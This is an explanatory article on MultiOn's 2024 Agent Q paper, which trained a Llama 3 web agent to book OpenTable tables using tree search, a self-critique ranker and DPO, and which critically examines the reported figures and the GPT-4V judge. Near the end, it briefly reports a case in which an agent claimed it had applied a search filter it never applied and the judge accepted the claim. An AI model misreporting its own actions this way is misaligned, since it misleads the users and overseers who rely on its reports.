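# Agent Q: MultiOn's 2024 paper on search and self-critique for web agents

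## What Agent Q is and the problem it addressed

Agent Q is a method for training a language model to carry out tasks on websites. The model explores a site by trying branching sequences of actions. At each step, a critic (a language model prompted for this role) ranks the possible next actions. Further training then makes the model more likely to choose the better actions. In *Agent Q* (2024), Putta, Mills and colleagues reported that, after a single day of data collection, the method raised the success rate of Meta's language model Llama 3 70B at booking tables on the restaurant site OpenTable from 18.6% to 81.7%. When the trained model could also search while making the booking, its success rate was 95.4%.

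A web agent is a language model that operates a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling to complete a user's task. Many companies and laboratories were building web agents in 2024, but most of the agents failed at most of the tasks researchers set them.

### MultiOn, the authors and the two versions of the paper

The work came from MultiOn, a startup that appears on the paper's title page as "The AGI Company". Divyansh (Div) Garg and Omar Shaya founded it in early 2023, after meeting in a Stanford class that Garg had created. Its product was a browser extension with an agent that carried out typed requests, such as ordering food or answering an email. When the newsletter Cerebral Valley interviewed Garg in early 2024, MultiOn had six full-time staff, more than 10,000 beta users and backing from General Catalyst and Amazon's Alexa Fund. Dinner reservations had featured in the demos that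 made the company known in late 2023, and Garg said accuracy needed a lot of work that year. The paper's work on booking tables reliably was therefore close to the company's own product, which is relevant when interpreting its results.

Five of the seven authors listed MultiOn as their affiliation: Pranav Putta, Edmund Mills, Naman Garg, Sumeet Motwani and Divyansh Garg. Putta's other 2024 papers listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, are about robots and how they navigate. Motwani's profile at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, lists collusion and safety in agents trained by reinforcement learning as research interests.

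The remaining two, Chelsea Finn and Rafael Rafailov, were at Stanford, and the training method is largely theirs. Both had co-written *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method of that name (DPO), with Rafailov as first author. DPO trains a model on pairs of options, one better and one worse, to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. Earlier methods of learning from preferences first trained a separate model to predict which answers people would like, then used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. DPO skips both steps. Rafailov was already helping MultiOn when Garg was interviewed.

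The team released two versions of the work in 2024. The shorter one, *Agent Q: Combining Search, Self-Critique and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Web Agents* (2024), went to RLBRew, a workshop at that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference. The full paper followed as a preprint on 13 August. Both include the rise from 18.6% to 81.7%. Only the full paper includes the 95.4%, because the team had not yet tried test-time search (letting the agent search while it does the user's task) in the workshop version and mentioned it there as a promising direction.

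### How a web agent reads and acts

Putta and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to use OpenTable to book a table for four at the restaurant Cecconi's for May 22 at 7 PM. The agent receives this request first, and nearly everything it receives afterward is web pages.

Llama 3 70B reads only text, and the raw code of a modern web page is very long and mostly irrelevant to a booking. MultiOn's software therefore condenses each page, keeping the relevant visible parts and highlighting the elements the agent can use, such as buttons and text boxes. The agent refers to these elements by number. It receives the condensed text with a set of standing rules and a short record of its past actions.

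The agent does not receive the pages it has already visited, because several pages together, even in condensed form, were too long for the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Late in a booking, the agent may have a note that it set the party size to four, but not the page on which it did so. If the click had no effect, the note is still there, and the agent can detect the error only if something on the current page reveals it.

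On its first step, the agent writes a plan in ordinary language. At every step, it then writes a thought (its reasoning about what to do next), a browser command, and an explanation of that command. The alternation of thoughts and commands comes from ReAct, an earlier way of prompting language models. Only the command acts on the website. The agent can click an element, type into it, clear it or submit it, scroll up or down, go to an address, or ask the user for help. The model that produces these outputs is called the policy, and the full sequence of pages and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

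In one successful trajectory from the workshop version, the agent writes a correct plan, searches for the restaurant and clicks on the right result. It changes the party size, date and time in steps three to eight, then enters the user's contact details and completes the reservation in step nine. Most bookings took longer, with an average of 13.9 steps. The browser might start in the wrong city, so the agent needs extra steps to find the restaurant. If the requested time is unavailable, the agent may have to take the nearest free slot, and if the restaurant offers a choice of indoor or outdoor seating, it should ask the user.

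### Why these agents were weak in 2024

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of test tasks, WebArena and VisualWebArena, set on simulated copies of shops, forums and similar sites. People completed 78% of the WebArena tasks and 89% of the VisualWebArena tasks, while agents typically completed fewer than 20%, even with the best models of the day. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse on longer VisualWebArena tasks, completing 34.2% of those that a person could do in three actions or fewer and 10.2% of those that needed ten or more.

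An agent can look competent on any single page and still fail most bookings, because small errors add up over a long task. If an agent chooses correctly 89% of the time at each step and can never recover from a mistake, it will finish about 20% of 14-step tasks, roughly where Llama 3 started on OpenTable. To finish 82%, it would have to be right 98.6% of the time at each step. These figures only give a sense of scale, since real agents do sometimes recover and some steps are much harder than others.

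The usual remedy was to record skilled people doing the tasks and train the model to copy them. But skilled people seldom end up on the wrong page, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from that mistake. When an agent trained this way makes a small error, it ends up in a situation its training did not cover and is then more likely to make another. Two failures in the workshop version's appendix illustrate how this can happen on a live site. In one, the agent set the date and time in OpenTable's search bar and continued as if it had set them for the reservation. In the other, it kept clicking the same text box while nothing on the page changed.

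A model can also learn from its own attempts. In reinforced fine-tuning (RFT), researchers have the model try each task many times, then train it on the trajectories that succeeded. This is simple and needs no human demonstrations, but it discards the failures, which contain the mistakes the model most needs to stop making. For an agent that starts with an 18.6% success rate, that means discarding more than four in five attempts. RFT also trains the model on any unnecessary steps in a successful trajectory, such as six steps of wandering before it books the right table.

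DPO can use the failures, since it needs a worse option to compare with the better one. In its simplest form for agents, it compares a whole successful trajectory with a whole failed one for the same request. This leaves the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps deserve credit or blame for the result. Suppose the agent finds Cecconi's, sets the party to four, picks the wrong day and completes the booking. The "failed" label applies equally to all 14 or so steps, although most of them were fine. Feedback based only on the result of the whole attempt is called outcome supervision. With enough attempts, the good steps should become distinguishable from the bad because they appear more often in successes, but every attempt on a live website takes time.

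The team met this problem in their own experiments. They first applied DPO to whole trajectories in WebShop, a simulated online store where a task takes about seven steps. The trained agent improved, but it nearly always chose from the first page of search results instead of clicking "Next". Putta and colleagues concluded that the final result alone was not enough to teach the agent how to explore. This is plausible, but the base model had already been trained on WebShop demonstrations, which may partly explain the habit.

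### What existed already, and what Agent Q joined together

One response to these problems was to leave the model unchanged and give it more than one chance. In a tree search, the agent can try several actions from the same page, returning to an earlier page to try another when one goes badly. Koh and colleagues did this on the simulated sites. GPT-4o proposed up to five actions on a page, the program carried them out, and GPT-4o, prompted separately as a judge, scored how promising the resulting pages looked. The search then continued from the best page. Success on VisualWebArena rose from 18.9% to 26.4% with GPT-4o, and from 7.6% to 16.7% with Llama 3 70B, the model that MultiOn would use. Success also depended on the quality of the judge. On a subset of 200 tasks, the success rate was 37.0% with GPT-4o as judge and 43.5% with the benchmark's answer key in its place.

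Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, had used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method that favors branches that have done well or have been tried little. With GPT-3.5 on WebShop, a simulated store, it raised success from 28% to 38% on a test of 50 shopping instructions; human experts reach 59.6%. However, the search could make up to 30 attempts at each instruction, and it used the store's score for each purchase to decide when to stop, which a real shop doesn't provide.

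Neither approach trained the model, and whatever a search discovered was lost by the next task. The user also pays for the extra model calls on every task. Koh and colleagues reported that their largest search made up to 20 times as many calls.

Researchers working on mathematics had found a way to train a model on what a search discovers. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, ran MCTS over the steps of a written solution. At each depth, they paired the candidate steps with the highest and lowest estimated values, and they trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The estimates combined the correctness of the final answer with the model's confidence in each step. Training on these pairs addresses credit assignment fairly directly, because the two options differ at one step and the training signal applies to that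 step. With Mistral 7B, a small open model, accuracy rose by 5.9 points to 81.8% on grade-school word problems and by 5.8 points to 34.7% on competition mathematics.

Agent Q combines the two lines of work on a live website, OpenTable. It runs the search there in advance, then uses the search results and the critic's rankings together to form pairs of better and worse actions on the same page. DPO trains the policy on these pairs. None of the parts was new, and Putta and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues among those who had found step-by-step feedback useful for reasoning. They mostly added the setting, which is harder to work in than a mathematics problem. A program can go back a step in a written solution by deleting text, but on a website the "back" button can lose what the agent has typed, and some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to undo. A table that was free during one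 attempt may be taken by the next. There is also no answer key, so the team had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, judge whether each booking was correct.

Because the search happens before anyone uses the agent, the trained agent can work in one direct attempt, with no more computation than usual. The 81.7% figure is for attempts of this kind. Putta and colleagues call them "zero-shot", which usually means that a model has had no training examples of the task. Here it means only that the agent does not search while it works. The model had already trained on a day's worth of OpenTable bookings.

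## How Agent Q searches, ranks actions and learns

A training round starts with a batch of booking requests. For each request, Agent Q builds a tree in which each node is a web page and the agent's record of what it has done so far, and each branch is an action it could take next. Agent Q grows the tree by attempting the booking many times.

The search closely follows the one in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023). The one large difference is that Agent Q acts in a real browser and sees how the site responds. Hao and colleagues had the language model predict the result of each step, so their search took place entirely in text.

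### Proposing and ranking actions

When the search reaches a new page, the policy proposes K actions. A web agent can type anything into a text box, so the search can't list every possible action the way a chess program lists every legal move. It considers only the actions the policy suggests. If none of them is good, more searching from that page won't help. Language models tend to repeat themselves when asked the same thing several times, so Putta and colleagues used a high sampling temperature, which makes the output more random, and instructed the policy to be creative. In WebShop, K = 3 and K = 5 gave almost the same results.

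The critic then ranks the proposals. Its prompt contains the agent's own instructions and the list of proposed actions, with some feedback on each. The critic replies with its reasoning and the number of the best action. The program removes that action from the list and queries the critic again, repeating this until it has a full ranking. In one of Putta and colleagues' examples, the policy proposes setting the date and time, selecting a restaurant, or going to the OpenTable homepage, and the critic ranks going to the homepage first.

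Agent Q uses this ranking to guide the search on a new page and later to build the training pairs. Every action's Q-value, its estimated chance of success, starts at zero, so the search needs the critic's ranking for a better starting point than chance. *AirRAG* (2025), which applies a similar search to answering questions from documents, notes that zero starting values make the first expansions of the tree random.

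### Choosing which action to try

After that first choice, the search picks actions by a rule called UCB1 (short for "upper confidence bound"). At each page, it takes the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(h, a) + c · √( ln N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)) )

Here h is the page with the agent's history, and a is one of the proposed actions. Q(h, a) is the share of attempts through a that have succeeded so far. N(h) is the number of times the search has chosen an action on this page, N(h, a) is the number of times it chose a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term favors actions that have succeeded more often. The second favors actions the search has rarely tried, and it grows slowly while the search keeps choosing other actions. The exploration constant c sets the weight of the second term.

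In an invented example, a user wants to book a table for May 22, and the agent is on the restaurant's page. Action A opens the date menu in the reservation form, B sets the date in the site's search bar, and C presses "Find a table" without changing the date. The search has visited this state 10 times, and c is 1.

| Action | Successes | Q-value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
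| B | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| C | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A has the best record, but B has had only two tries, so the search takes B next. It continues down the tree in the same way until it reaches a page it has not yet explored. From there the policy plays on alone until the attempt ends. A separate model, the outcome judge, gives the finished attempt a score R of 1 for a correct booking and 0 for anything else. The program then goes back up the path and updates every action on it:

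Q(h, a) ← ( Q(h, a) · N(h, a) + R ) / ( N(h, a) + 1 )

N(h, a) ← N(h, a) + 1

The Q-value is a running average. In the example the attempt fails, so B's record becomes 1 success in 3 attempts and its Q-value falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The new scores are 1.23 for A, 1.11 for B and 0.77 for C, so the search goes back to A.

The 1 under the square root departs slightly from the usual rule, which *AirRAG* gives without it. Under the usual rule, an untried action has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every action once before repeating any. The extra 1 makes the bonus finite. If the first action keeps succeeding and c is 1, the search will take it nine times before trying anything else. The critic's first choice can therefore matter a good deal. The search can also end up with little to compare, since a training pair needs two actions that it has tried.

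Every action on a successful path gets the full score of 1, however long the path was. The workshop version included a discount factor, which can reduce the value of more distant rewards, but the full paper sets it to 1. An unnecessary step therefore gets a lower search value only if it leads to more failures, though the critic may still rank it low.

### From search values to training pairs

The search values rest on few attempts. An action that really succeeds 30% of the time will fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so C's 0 of 3 is weak evidence that C is hopeless. This is the other place where Agent Q uses the critic. For each action, it blends the search value with a value based on the critic's ranking:

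Q(blended) = α · Q(search) + (1 − α) · Q(critic)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Putta and colleagues justify the blend by treating the ranking as evidence of an implicit estimate of each action's value. They do not say how they turn a rank into a number, so the example will assume scores of 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0 for last. It will also assume that α is 0.5 and that the critic ranks A first, C second and B last.

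| Action | Search value | Critic's score | Blended Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.0 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The program now compares every pair of actions the search has tried on this page and keeps the pairs whose blended Q-values differ by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it keeps "A over B" (a gap of 0.63) and "A over C" (0.55). It drops the pair of B and C (0.08), which is probably wise, since the search and the critic disagree about which is better.

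The settings affect which pairs the program uses for training. If α were 1, only the search would count, the gap between A and B would be 0.27, and the program would drop that pair. It would keep "B over C" instead, and train the policy to prefer setting the date in the wrong place to not setting it at all. Putta and colleagues give no values for α, the threshold, c or β (a setting in the training step), so anyone repeating the work has to choose them.

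A ranking also doesn't show how good the actions are or how much they differ in quality. Three excellent actions get the same scores as three terrible ones. If two actions work equally well, the critic still has to rank one above the other, and if the scores are evenly spaced, that alone could be enough to create a training pair.

### The DPO loss and the replay buffer

For each pair, DPO compares how likely the policy is to produce each action now with how likely it was before training. Call the better action w and the worse one l. Let p be an action's current likelihood and p₀ its likelihood under the reference policy, the version of the model from which training starts. The loss, which training tries to make small, is:

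loss = −ln σ( β · ( ln( p(w) / p₀(w) ) − ln( p(l) / p₀(l) ) ) )

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, p equals p₀ for both actions, so the expression inside σ is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training makes A twice as likely as before and B half as likely, the expression inside σ becomes 0.69, σ gives 0.67, and the loss falls to 0.41. The formula doesn't include the gap in Q-values, so once a pair has passed the threshold, a gap of 0.31 counts as much as a gap of 0.95.

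An "action" here is everything the model writes at that step, including its reasoning and the browser command, so DPO trains both. Putta and colleagues found many cases in which the agent meant to click a particular date or time but gave the wrong element number. The critic caught these errors easily, but DPO then makes the whole step less likely, including any sensible reasoning that came before the wrong number.

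DPO normally keeps two copies of the model in memory, one to train and one to compute p₀. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the second copy takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Agent Q does not need the second copy, because p₀ never changes for an action that the model has already written. Agent Q records p₀ when the policy produces the action and stores it with the trajectory in a replay buffer, which holds past attempts for use in training.

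The team also used the buffer to make training more stable. They had first alternated between collecting fresh data and training on it, but the results varied a lot from run to run. Training from an accumulated store worked better, and they attributed this to the data changing less during training. The full algorithm repeats this round several times, with each new policy collecting the next batch of data. The team ran only one round for the workshop version, which already included the 81.7% result, because they lacked time and computing power.

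### Critic, outcome judge and policy

Agent Q uses three models. The policy proposes actions and plays attempts through to the end, and it is the only model that training changes. The critic ranks the proposed actions during an attempt, before the outcome is known. The outcome judge, which is GPT-4V on OpenTable, scores only finished attempts. In the formulas above, the judge supplies R and the critic supplies Q(critic).

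Putta and colleagues call the critic's role "self-critique" because the critic starts from the same base model as the policy. The description becomes less accurate during training, which updates only the policy. It fits WebShop poorly from the start, because in the workshop version the critic was Llama 3 70B, while the policy was xLAM, a version of Mixtral trained for agent tasks.

A model can learn from a critic that has no more knowledge than it does, probably in part because picking the best of five written-out actions is easier than producing the best one at the first attempt. The judge's verdicts also add outside information, because they depend on what happened on the site. The critic can't easily correct a misunderstanding that it shares with the policy. If the base model treats the date in the search bar as the date of the reservation, the critic may well rank B first. Putta and colleagues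 thought that training the critic too would likely help, but left it for later work.

### Theorem 1 and how far it applies

The paper gives a mathematical reason for building pairs from Q-values. Theorem 1 assumes an ideal case in which each Q-value is optimal, meaning that it equals the chance of success if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. It also assumes that the pairs are labeled partly at random, with action w beating action l with probability σ(Q(w) − Q(l)). Under these conditions, DPO recovers the optimal policy, defined as the best trade-off between succeeding and staying close to the reference policy, where β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away. This policy multiplies each action's probability under the reference policy by exp(Q/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

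Suppose actions A, B and C have optimal Q-values of 0.60, 0.33 and 0, the initial policy is equally likely to choose each, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy then chooses A 53% of the time, B 31% and C 16%.

Agent Q does not meet these conditions, so the theorem motivates the method without guaranteeing its result. For example, the search measures how often attempts succeed when the current policy finishes them, rather than finding optimal Q-values. An action that leads to a page where this policy always gets stuck will score 0, even if a better agent would book the table from there. The search does better than the policy alone because it spends more attempts on promising branches, but a few attempts per action won't produce optimal Q-values.

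Putta and colleagues adapted the theorem from a more modest one by Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. That theorem uses advantages, which measure how much a step raises the chance of success when some chosen policy takes the remaining steps. If the labels follow those advantages, DPO gives the same result as a known reinforcement learning method that favors high-advantage steps. *GPO* (2025), a later method for training models to reason, uses the same argument with advantages measured under the reference policy. Neither result requires optimal Q-values or guarantees the best possible policy. These results better describe what one round of Agent Q could achieve, which is an improvement over the current policy.

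The labels depart further from the theorem. In the theorem, A would beat B in only 57% of comparisons, since σ(0.27) is 0.57. Even an action that always succeeds would beat one that always fails only 73% of the time. DPO learns the size of the gap from this randomness. Agent Q instead always labels the action with the higher blended Q-value as the winner. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if one option always wins, the loss keeps falling as the other's likelihood goes to zero. A larger β can slow this down but doesn't change the end point. The winner's likelihood may fall too, as long as the loser's falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to outputs that don't appear in the training data.

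*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) raises the same problem for mathematics, where answers are plainly right or wrong. Correct and incorrect solutions often share much of their text, so penalizing the incorrect ones too heavily can make the model worse overall.

In the example, long enough training would push the probabilities of B and C toward zero instead of toward 31% and 16%. The user loses nothing if A is the best action. But if C was just unlucky in its three tries, Agent Q's fixed labels could eliminate it, while the theorem's random labels would only make it somewhat less likely. A short round of training stops well before that point, which may be why the fixed labels did no obvious harm on OpenTable.

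Even with perfect labels, another limit would remain. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that a policy can lower its DPO loss and still prefer the worse option if the reference policy preferred it strongly enough. If the policy had started out ten times as likely to choose B as A, then with the same Q-values and β, the optimal policy of Theorem 1 would still choose B about six times as often as A. The agent is therefore hardest to correct on pages where it started with a strong preference for the wrong action, which are also the pages where a booking agent most needs correction.

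The method could still work. Setlur and colleagues also departed from their own theorem. In most of their experiments, they took incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, estimated the value of each step by having the model finish the solution from there, and used the first step with the lowest value as the losing option, with no random labels. Training on these pairs matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on eight times as many problems. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones made the model worse as the number of problems grew.

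## What the experiments measured and what the numbers support

Putta and colleagues tested Agent Q in WebShop, the simulated store, and on OpenTable. xLAM, the model they used in WebShop, failed every OpenTable booking, so they used a different model there, which makes these two separate experiments. In WebShop, test-time search helped a lot, but Agent Q's own training helped hardly at all. On OpenTable, both helped.

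### WebShop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a store with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Paid workers wrote 12,087 shopping instructions for it, such as a request for black-and-blue sneakers under $90 that are good in the rain. A program scores each purchase on the type of product, the requested attributes and options, and the price. A purchase must get a full score to count as a success, but it doesn't have to be one particular product.

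Putta and colleagues used 11,000 of the instructions for training and kept 1,087 for testing.

| Agent or person | Success rate |
|---|---|
| xLAM | 28.6% |
| xLAM after RFT | 31.3% |
| xLAM after outcome-only DPO | 40.6% |
| xLAM after Agent Q training | about 41.5% |
| xLAM with test-time search | 48.4% |
| Agent Q with test-time search | 50.5% |
| Average human | 50.0% |
| Expert human | 59.6% |

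The 41.5% is the 40.6% from outcome-only DPO plus the 0.9 points that Putta and colleagues report for Agent Q's training. The DPO result is slightly uncertain because the caption of their WebShop chart gives 37.5%. The 40.6% is probably right, since the text also puts DPO 9.3 points ahead of RFT and the workshop version gives the same 40.6%. For Agent Q's training, the workshop version reports 42.03% or 42.4%, depending on how many actions the policy proposed per page. The full paper doesn't explain why its figure is lower.

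The agent with search scored half a percentage point higher than the average human, a lead of about five tasks out of 1,087, which Putta and colleagues describe in their abstract as beating average human performance. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,087), or about 3 points either way. The human figure has a margin of about 4 points, since it comes from a different test set of 500 instructions. Both margins are larger than the lead, so a fair reading is that the agent and the average human did equally well.

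The "average human" is also a loose standard, because it comes from eight paid workers whose success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%. Yao and colleagues noticed that some workers lacked the patience the task requires. Their experts, the best seven of the thirteen workers they trained, succeeded 59.6% of the time. Agent Q with search was 9 points behind them, a gap that sampling error is unlikely to explain.

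Search alone raised xLAM's success rate by 19.8 points. Agent Q's training then added another 2.1 points, and without search it beat ordinary DPO by 0.9 points. Both gains are small enough to be noise. Putta and colleagues attribute the modest result to WebShop's short tasks and conclude that the model could work out from the final result alone which steps mattered. In the workshop version, however, they had concluded from the same DPO result that the agent could not learn full credit assignment this way.

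In the workshop version, Putta and colleagues also tested a simpler method: they had xLAM try each task eight times and counted the task as a success if any attempt succeeded. This "best of 8" beat the DPO-trained agent and came close to the human average, so it did about as well as tree search with the same model. When the DPO-trained model also had several attempts, it beat xLAM without DPO by only 0.2 points. This suggests that DPO mostly taught the model to do on the first attempt what it could already do in eight, and enabled it to complete few new tasks.

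If each xLAM attempt had an independent 28.6% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed on 93% of tasks. The actual figure was near 50%, so the attempts must have been far from independent. Some tasks were well within the model's ability, and on many others it failed every time. The low sampling temperature of 0.2 probably contributed by making repeated attempts more alike.

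There was plenty of room for a more thorough search. Yao and colleagues built a program that could see the hidden score and tried every combination of options for every product in the search results. It succeeded on 85.4% of tasks using just the instruction as its search query, but it needed hundreds or thousands of steps per task.

### OpenTable

On OpenTable, the team started from Llama 3 70B. Because its success rate was low, they first trained it with a round of RFT and did all further training from the resulting model.

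| Model and training | Test-time search | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, no further training | No | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o, no further training | No | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 after RFT on 600 successful trajectories | No | 67.2% |
| RFT, then outcome-only DPO | No | 71.8% |
| RFT, then MCTS training without the critic | No | 75.2% |
| RFT, then full Agent Q training | No | 81.7% |
| RFT only | Yes | 84.3% |
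| RFT, then full Agent Q training | Yes | 95.4% |

The main reported gain, from 18.6% to 81.7%, is 63.1 points. RFT, already a standard method, accounts for 48.6 of those points, or 77%. Of the other 14.5, 8.0 came from later training on pairs from the search tree without the critic, and 6.5 came from adding the critic's rankings. Ordinary DPO on whole trajectories would have added 4.6 points instead of 14.5, so Agent Q's advantage over that simpler method was 9.9 points.

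RFT probably helped so much because the setting was new to Llama 3. Putta and colleagues attribute xLAM's 0% largely to its failure to follow the instructions for navigating live websites, and Llama 3 may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. A few hundred examples of successful bookings would teach a model both the command format and the site's layout. In WebShop, where xLAM had already trained on demonstrations, RFT added only 2.7 points.

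The paper also describes the gain as a "340% relative increase". This is the 63.1-point gain divided by the starting rate of 18.6%, so the final rate is about 4.4 times the starting rate. The percentage is large mainly because the starting rate was low. The relative increase over the RFT model is 22%. The failure rate is more useful to someone booking a table. It fell from 81% to 18%, and to just under 5% with search.

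Putta and colleagues do not give the number of OpenTable test tasks or any error bars, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. If each agent was tested on a separate set of tasks, each set would need about 300 tasks for the critic's 6.5-point gain to exceed the usual margin of error, and about 1,300 for the 3.4-point gap between ordinary DPO and MCTS training without the critic. The gain from RFT is large enough that a few dozen tasks would suffice. The paper therefore gives strong evidence that training on successful bookings helped, but weaker evidence about which later refinement mattered most.

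### What test-time search could see

Search raised the RFT model by 17.1 points, to 84.3%, higher than the fully trained agent without search. It raised the fully trained agent by 13.7 points, to 95.4%. Here, unlike in WebShop, Agent Q's training still helped when search was available, adding 11.1 points.

The paper doesn't say how many attempts the search could make at each booking or how it chose the final one, and both details are needed to interpret these figures. The search uses the outcome of each attempt, which is harmless during training. At test time, it could mean that the agent tries a booking, learns from GPT-4V that it failed, and tries again. If a task then counts as a success when any attempt passes, the result measures how often the agent succeeds within several tries, using GPT-4V's judgment to decide when to stop.

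A second try alone could account for a gain this large. An agent that succeeds 81.7% of the time would have a 96.7% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts, slightly above the reported 95.4%. For the RFT model, two attempts would give 89%, against the reported 84.3%. Real attempts at the same booking are not independent, as the WebShop results show, so actual retries would succeed less often. The obvious comparison would have been a "best of N" test on OpenTable with the same number of attempts, but Putta and colleagues don't report one.

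The search may instead have used only the critic's rankings, or explored first and then carried out the most promising sequence once. In either case, 95.4% would be a much more impressive result, because the agent would have picked the right sequence without being told which one was right. A user can benefit from retries too, but only if the agent can recognize a failed booking and undo it.

### GPT-4V as the judge

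To judge each booking on OpenTable, GPT-4V received a condensed history of the agent's actions and a screenshot of the final page, and it checked four conditions:

- the date and time were correct
- the party size was correct
- the user's details were correct
- the agent had clicked to complete the reservation

The stated conditions did not require GPT-4V to check the restaurant, though it might have noticed a booking at the wrong one anyway. It is also unclear how the first condition applied when the requested time was unavailable and the agent had to take the nearest free slot.

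Putta and colleagues also tried Llama 3 70B as the judge. They found that a model with vision was significantly more accurate, "as measured by human validation", but they do not report how often either model agreed with people.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives reason for caution about model judges. It compared the verdicts of 12 such judges with those of experts on 1,302 web-agent trajectories. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each one passed were failures. One judge, like Agent Q's, was given the agent's actions and the final screenshot. Its precision was 67.6% overall, ranging from 59.3% on complex office tasks to 96.4% on basic ones. Booking a table, judged against a short checklist, is probably closer to the basic tasks.

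Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?* that a GPT-4o judge shown only the final screenshot and the actions agreed with people 79.4% of the time. Its agreement fell on longer attempts, where evidence from earlier pages matters more. Their own judge, which first picks out the important screenshots, agreed with people 85.7% of the time when it used a newer model.

The most damaging errors are false positives, where the judge passes a failed attempt. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured false-positive rates of at least 45% for one widely used judge and at least 22% for Xue and colleagues' judge. Their own system, which checks every screenshot against a list of criteria, had a rate of 1% to 8%. Human reviewers also missed failures. After seeing this system's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts,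 nearly all from success to failure. Even careful human validation by Putta and colleagues could therefore have missed some errors.

Agent Q's own results put a rough limit on how much GPT-4V's false positives could have inflated the success rate. GPT-4V passed only 18.6% of untrained Llama 3's attempts, so its false-positive rate on those attempts was at most 18.6%. If it passed the trained agent's failures at the same rate and never rejected a good booking, the agent's true success rate would be about 78%, compared with the reported 81.7%. At a false-positive rate of 45%, it would be about 67%, and most of the improvement would still be real.

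The trained agent's failures were probably harder to spot, because a trained agent is more likely to finish a booking with one detail wrong, while an untrained one often never finishes. GPT-4V also supplied the training reward, so any booking with a mistake it reliably missed would have counted as a success in both training and the test.

Small error rates in GPT-4V's verdicts matter most at the start of training, when successes are rare. If GPT-4V judged just 5% of untrained Llama 3's failures to be successes, then about 23% of the attempts it judged successful would have been failures, or nearly 140 in a set of 600 such trajectories. Test-time search could magnify these errors if it used GPT-4V's verdicts. With a 5% chance of a false pass on each attempt, ten independent attempts at an impossible booking would have a 40% chance of including at least one false pass.

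Looking up the reservation itself, for example in the restaurant's system, would have been a better check. In *OpenComputer* (2026), code that read the application's actual state matched the human verdict on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while a language model judge matched it on 95. MultiOn didn't control OpenTable and had no such access, but having people check a few hundred bookings and publishing the agreement rate would have removed much of the doubt.

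### Failures and the limits of one site

Of the workshop version's two example failures, a judge could catch the click loop more easily than the date set in the search bar. The looping agent never completed a reservation, so almost any judge would mark the attempt as a failure.

The date error is harder to catch. If the agent had completed the booking, its history would have recorded a date it never selected. GPT-4V could have caught the error if the final page showed the real date, but otherwise it would have had only the agent's mistaken account. Lù and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge accepted the claim.

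Putta and colleagues do not count how often each kind of failure occurred or say whether these two occurred before or after training. The failures, which make up the remaining 18.3%, could be mostly harmless, such as getting stuck, or mostly bookings for the wrong day, which would matter much more to a user.

All of the OpenTable results also come from one site and one kind of task. The team generated the requests with a program that combined restaurant names, dates, times and user details, so they had much the same structure. The agent could do well by learning where OpenTable puts its date menu and which button completes a booking, so the results are weak evidence of a general ability to use the web. Xue and colleagues' test set, by comparison, has 300 tasks on 136 sites.

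A simple way to test whether an agent has learned a more general skill is to try it on another site. Yao and colleagues tested a shopping agent trained only in WebShop, where its success rate was 28.7%. Without further training, it succeeded on 25% of 100 instructions on Amazon and 21% on eBay, so most of what it had learned carried over. Putta and colleagues don't report testing the OpenTable agent on another booking site.

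## Reception, safety limits and later research

### From announcement to product

MultiOn announced Agent Q on 13 August 2024 as a "breakthrough" and promised it to developers and consumers "later this year", with a waitlist for early access. Its post on X that day advertised a 340% improvement over Llama 3. Its August newsletter put the figure at 440%, apparently mistaking the ratio of the two success rates for the increase.

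Early press coverage was enthusiastic and stayed close to the company's description. TechBriefly's *How MultiOn AI Agent Q is changing AI* (2024) repeated the company's promise of a release that year, and Çıtak (2024), in *Multion AI Agent Q is alive!*, credited the agent with "human-like adaptability".

Garg faced harder questions in November 2024 on "The Evolution of AI Agents", an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. The host, Nathan Labenz, who had a small investment in MultiOn, thought that Agent Q had scored about 95% in both test environments and had beaten people at that level. Garg did not correct him, although only the OpenTable score was that high and the comparison with people came from WebShop.

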